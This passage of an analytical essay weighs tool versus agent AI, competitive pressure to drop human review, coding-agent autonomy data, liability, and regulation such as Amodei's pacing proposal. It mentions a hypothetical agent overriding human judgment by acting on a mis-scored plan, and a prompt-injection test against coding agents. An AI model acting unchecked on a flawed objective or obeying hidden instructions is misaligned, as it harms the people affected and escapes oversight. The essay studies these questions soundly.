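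People would then make different decisions from the ones Karnofsky had in mind. They would describe the harm, set the threshold and choose the tests, none of which has to happen at machine speed. Drexler would call this work guidance. But if they forgot to include the hydrants in their description of the harm, the program would lower the pressure that night without anyone having seen the plan.

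## Competition to drop the check, and rules that would require it

Under each of the three responses so far, a machine carries out most decisions without anyone's approval. A company could reject all three and keep a person checking every decision. Critics of Tool AI doubt it could do so for long, because customers would move to rivals whose machines act without waiting for approval.

### Why agents might win

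*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two arguments that competition favors dropping the human check, one about cost and one about ability. The cost argument is that users want results more than advice. A driver would rather be at the destination than know the best route, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is good for a few microseconds. Someone has to act on a tool's advice, and that person costs money and, by Amdahl's law, takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster.

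Branwen illustrates the result with "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing, but people who were not grandmasters could still add a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes a misclick. People now help mainly by preparing openings.

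A reviewer who knows something the scoring rule leaves out can stay useful long after the machine has become better at searching for plans. The water company's program needed a person to supply the information about the hydrants, whereas a chess program needs no such help because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning.

Branwen expected the pressure to drop human checks to be especially strong in war. The US Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. Branwen accepted that law or the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places, but expected the pressure to remain and users to generally prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools.

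Branwen argues that a program becomes more intelligent when it can choose its own data and decide how to use its computing time. Suppose the engineer wants to find the lowest pressure at which a hydrant still works, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random pressures would take roughly 1,000 tries. A program that chooses each test can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten. In simple problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε random tests, or about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones.

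The same advantage appears throughout modern AI, where programs do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a question, and which examples to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learned to predict human players' moves, and Branwen counts that version as a Tool AI. AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in human games.

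But most of these choices have no effect outside the computer. People give up no control when a program spends longer on a hard question, and AlphaGo played its practice games in simulation. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones on the board. The hydrant tests do affect the world, but a tool can recommend each one and wait for permission. Approving ten tests at 30 seconds each adds five minutes, and letting the tool choose them still avoids 990 tests.

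A tool could therefore have much of the ability that Branwen attributes to agents. It would fall behind where learning takes millions of real-world trials, because nobody could approve each one. Branwen's example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learns from the rewards its recommendations receive. A tool trained on rewards may also lack the separate scoring step that made Karnofsky expect honesty.

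### A proof and its assumptions

Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can send messages and take other actions. Where the other actions don't help, it can do without them and behave exactly like a tool. The agent's options therefore include all of the tool's:

```
best result with messages and actions ≥ best result with messages only
```

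This is true of any larger set of options. Whether a real agent achieves the better result depends on further assumptions. Branwen states that the agent must have enough data to learn when it should not act, and must look far enough ahead for the benefits of what it learns to outweigh the losses from experimenting. A program that had to learn about hydrants by letting them run dry would have trouble meeting either condition in a city with one large fire a year.

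The proof also assumes that the agent chooses the best option, but an agent chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose the program scores lower pressure at 10 and new mains at 6, but their true values to the city, including the danger of fire, are −50 and 6. A tool displays both plans, the engineer notices the problem with the hydrants and chooses new mains, and the city gets 6. An agent lowers the pressure because that plan scores higher, and the city gets −50. Asking the engineer was one of the agent's options, but it had no way of knowing that its score was wrong. This risk was Karnofsky's reason for wanting a tool.

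The inequality also doesn't show how large an agent's advantage will be. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and problems get harder.

### What users and suppliers did

In 2023, members of the forum where the debate began compared the predictions of 2012 with events since. Karnofsky had expected AGI to develop as a tool, and Yudkowsky had replied that this was far from obvious. One member credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in language models, which then mostly answered questions and left the rest to the user. But developers were already turning those models into agents as fast as they could, and the same member thought Branwen's forecast was proving more accurate. Another member pointed out that the models interpreted instructions with a good deal of common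 sense, while the machines in the early arguments took them literally.

The clearest evidence has since come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had more than doubled since late 2025. People who used Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom users gave an AI agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users who had completed around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

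Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong. But the interruptions are only weak evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

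The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. Cautious people may have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the program to suit how they liked to work.

Users had not given up as much control as they could have. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted agent runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, and Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. Few industries outside software had adopted agents. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

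People were also less involved in complex tasks. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as changing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks take more steps, so this is what one would expect if the time needed for checking limits how much people check.

By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules letting it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so many new users have not had to switch off manual approval themselves. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic reviewer.

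Branwen was therefore right about human review of each decision in programming, where such review is disappearing from the most popular products. But many users replaced it with a machine checker instead of removing all control.

### When control pays

Suppliers also compete on how well they control their agents. When Anthropic announced the new default, it publicized an outside test in which testers hid instructions meant to make coding agents harm their users. None of the 720 attempts worked on the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on an OpenAI model in Codex. Anthropic commissioned the test, so it is better evidence of what the company thinks customers care about than of which product is safer.

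In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case against the idea that competition destroys human control of AI. They expect people and organizations to stay in control of advanced AI, and the work of controlling it to make up a growing share of human work. They argue that badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business. Uber and Cruise gave up on building robotaxis after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had been more careful, expanded.

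They also see many options between approving every decision and approving none. Organizations can audit a system, monitor it, limit what it can access, and install automatic cut-offs like those on electrical circuits. Competition might eliminate the slowest of these and leave the others in place.

How much reason a company has to prevent errors depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose each decision earns $2, and one in 10,000 causes $50,000 of harm, an average of $5 per decision. One company has people check 1,000 decisions a day, at $0.50 each, and they catch 80% of the harmful ones. Its rival makes 61,000 unchecked decisions a day, the same 61-to-1 ratio as in the earlier example of a 30-second check.

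| Share of the harm that the company pays for | Daily profit with the check | Daily profit without the check |
|---|---|---|
| All | $500 | −$183,000 |
| One tenth | $1,400 | $91,500 |

If the companies pay for all the harm they cause, the rival's speed makes it lose money faster. If they pay for only a tenth of the harm, dropping the check is extremely profitable, and other people bear about $275,000 of harm a day. Strict liability can therefore reverse the competitive pressure that Branwen described without requiring human approval of decisions.

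Liability gives companies a reason to use whatever control works, which may not involve a person. If the first company's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful decisions, as Anthropic's testers did, it would lose $2.82 per decision under full liability. It would have to find a better checker or stop doing the work.

Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 million that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for a thousandth of it. If the disaster is rare enough, a careless company may take over the market before anything goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would deal with catastrophic risks mainly by making society more resilient. They oppose drastic restrictions based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because they consider the concept of superintelligence incoherent as usually described.

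Their argument also relies on change being slow enough for institutions to adapt. They expected the economic effects of AI to take decades, chiefly because organizations adopt new technology slowly, and the small share of agent use outside software is consistent with this. But AI development itself has sped up. METR, an AI safety nonprofit, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

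### The same delay for everyone

A rule requiring every company to keep the human check would prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by dropping it. Such a rule is the fourth response to the speed objection, and it does not make the check faster.

People had told Karnofsky that some team would probably build an agent to gain power quickly and get ahead of the others. In his 2012 critique, he replied that such a team would be ignoring the common-sense view that one should be very sure of a computer before letting it act in the world. He argued that a team that reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, because that would also slow it down. He thought the answer was security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

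This argument worked well against the Singularity Institute because it showed that the institute's own plan was just as exposed to a race. It was a weaker defense of Tool AI, because Karnofsky did not explain who would stop the reckless team or how anyone would find out what it was doing.

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, have since argued for such restrictions. In a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark wrote that nobody can win a race to AGI, because nobody knows how to control the result. He expected the American and Chinese governments each to conclude that setting safety standards for their own companies served their national interest. Companies could then compete to build tool AI, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals.

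Tegmark's argument depends on governments sharing his view of the danger. A government that believes it can control an AGI, or fears that its rival can, still has a reason to race.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out more detailed rules. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He proposes capping the computing used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second, with strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Both writers use "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky did, because a narrow system that acts by itself could qualify. Their proposals would keep the most powerful agents off the market but would not require a person to approve each decision.

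### What existing rules require

Current law seldom requires a human to check every decision. The best-known duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of their own automation bias, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains.

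A person on the loop can meet most of these requirements without causing delay. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities are exempt from this rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The EU presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify its rules.

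American policy on autonomous weapons does not require a "human in the loop" to approve each strike. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its formal check is on the weapon as a whole, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. The directive does not require these reviews for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The policy therefore accommodates the speed objection even where the decisions are about killing.

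### A wait between model generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a compulsory delay that would also apply to whole systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and external evaluators inside AI companies.

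Amodei's proposal added a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a sequence in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

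The wait would come once per generation, so it would not slow the thousands of decisions a model makes in ordinary use. Evaluators would have weeks to study one model, much as the chemist has a day to study one batch. A fixed wait also adds proportionally more delay as AI speeds up development. If a generation took 180 days to develop, a full stop of 60 to 90 days would make it 33% to 50% longer. If AI cut development to 30 days, the same stop would make it 200% to 300% longer. That growing delay would cripple a company trading shares, but the wait between generations is meant to limit the speed of AI development.

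In practice the delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that applying the rule to every improved model from January 2027 would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait.

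Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thought the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly.

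The fourteen-day wait is between 16% and 23% as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei calls it an experiment and may extend it, but The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. This directly supports Branwen's argument, because Amodei publicly argues for the longer wait, yet the company he runs has not adopted it while its rivals are free to ignore it.

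### Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, rejects the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that a large company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that they would not work for the many small custom models other businesses are building (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

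According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Sacks doubts that such rules would stay limited to those companies. In October he criticized an earlier draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because computing gets cheaper and a threshold that covers only the largest companies today may cover startups later. Aguirre's proposed cap on training is a hundred times higher than the bill's threshold.

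The criticism applies more to the audits than to the wait. The leading company would have to wait repeatedly while its competitors caught up, but a startup that never builds a significantly more capable model would never have to wait. Still, who gained would depend on the details. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race.

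*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need permission, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, and a common rule is meant to remove that disadvantage. By early December Congress had passed no such rule, and the leading companies had only signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

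### Enforcing a delay

A rule requiring human approval of every decision would be easy to satisfy without real checking. An inspector could confirm from the records that someone had clicked "approve" 5,000 times, but not that the person had read anything. Inspectors could look for suspiciously quick approvals or plant known errors, but that would measure how well people check, which is harder to write into law. The Decoder reports that Anthropic advised governments against requiring approval of every action because it adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company benefits from that advice, but its own experiment and several independent ones support it.

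A wait between generations involves far fewer events, each a large project that many employees know about, but it would still be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to know how a company uses a model internally, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. Inspectors would also have to decide which uses count, since a program that finds faults in the training software may make the next model both safer and more capable. And if the wait applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small enough steps.

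The penalty also has to outweigh the temptation. With q for the chance of getting caught, F for the fine and G for the profit from cheating, a company that cares only about money will comply when:

```
q × F > G
```

In the table above, the company that pays for a tenth of the harm would gain about $90,000 a day by dropping the check. If inspectors caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $900,000 for each day without the check to outweigh that gain. For a company that expected to win the whole market for advanced AI, the gain might be too large for any fine to match. Regulators would then need the power to stop the training or use of a model, which Amodei's plan would give them.

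No national law can bind a foreign competitor. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If every 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days, the lead would last two to four generations. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he supports coordinating with China on safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause first and use the time to negotiate.

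Verification would be harder under an agreement between governments, because each would have to let outsiders see its most valuable research or find another way to prove that it was complying. Without such proof, each side could suspect the other of cheating and cheat first as a result.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most diseases within five to ten years. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, delaying a cure by four months means about 33,000 more deaths. In the extreme case, if AI were about to prevent all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a four-month delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, that delay would still save more lives than it lost in expectation if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in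 400.

Whether a delay reduces the chance by that much depends on what people do with the time. A long wait could be justified if evaluators find a dangerous fault and have the power to keep the model out of use. If they have no reliable way to test the model, the company will know little more when it starts using it on day 91 than it did on day one.
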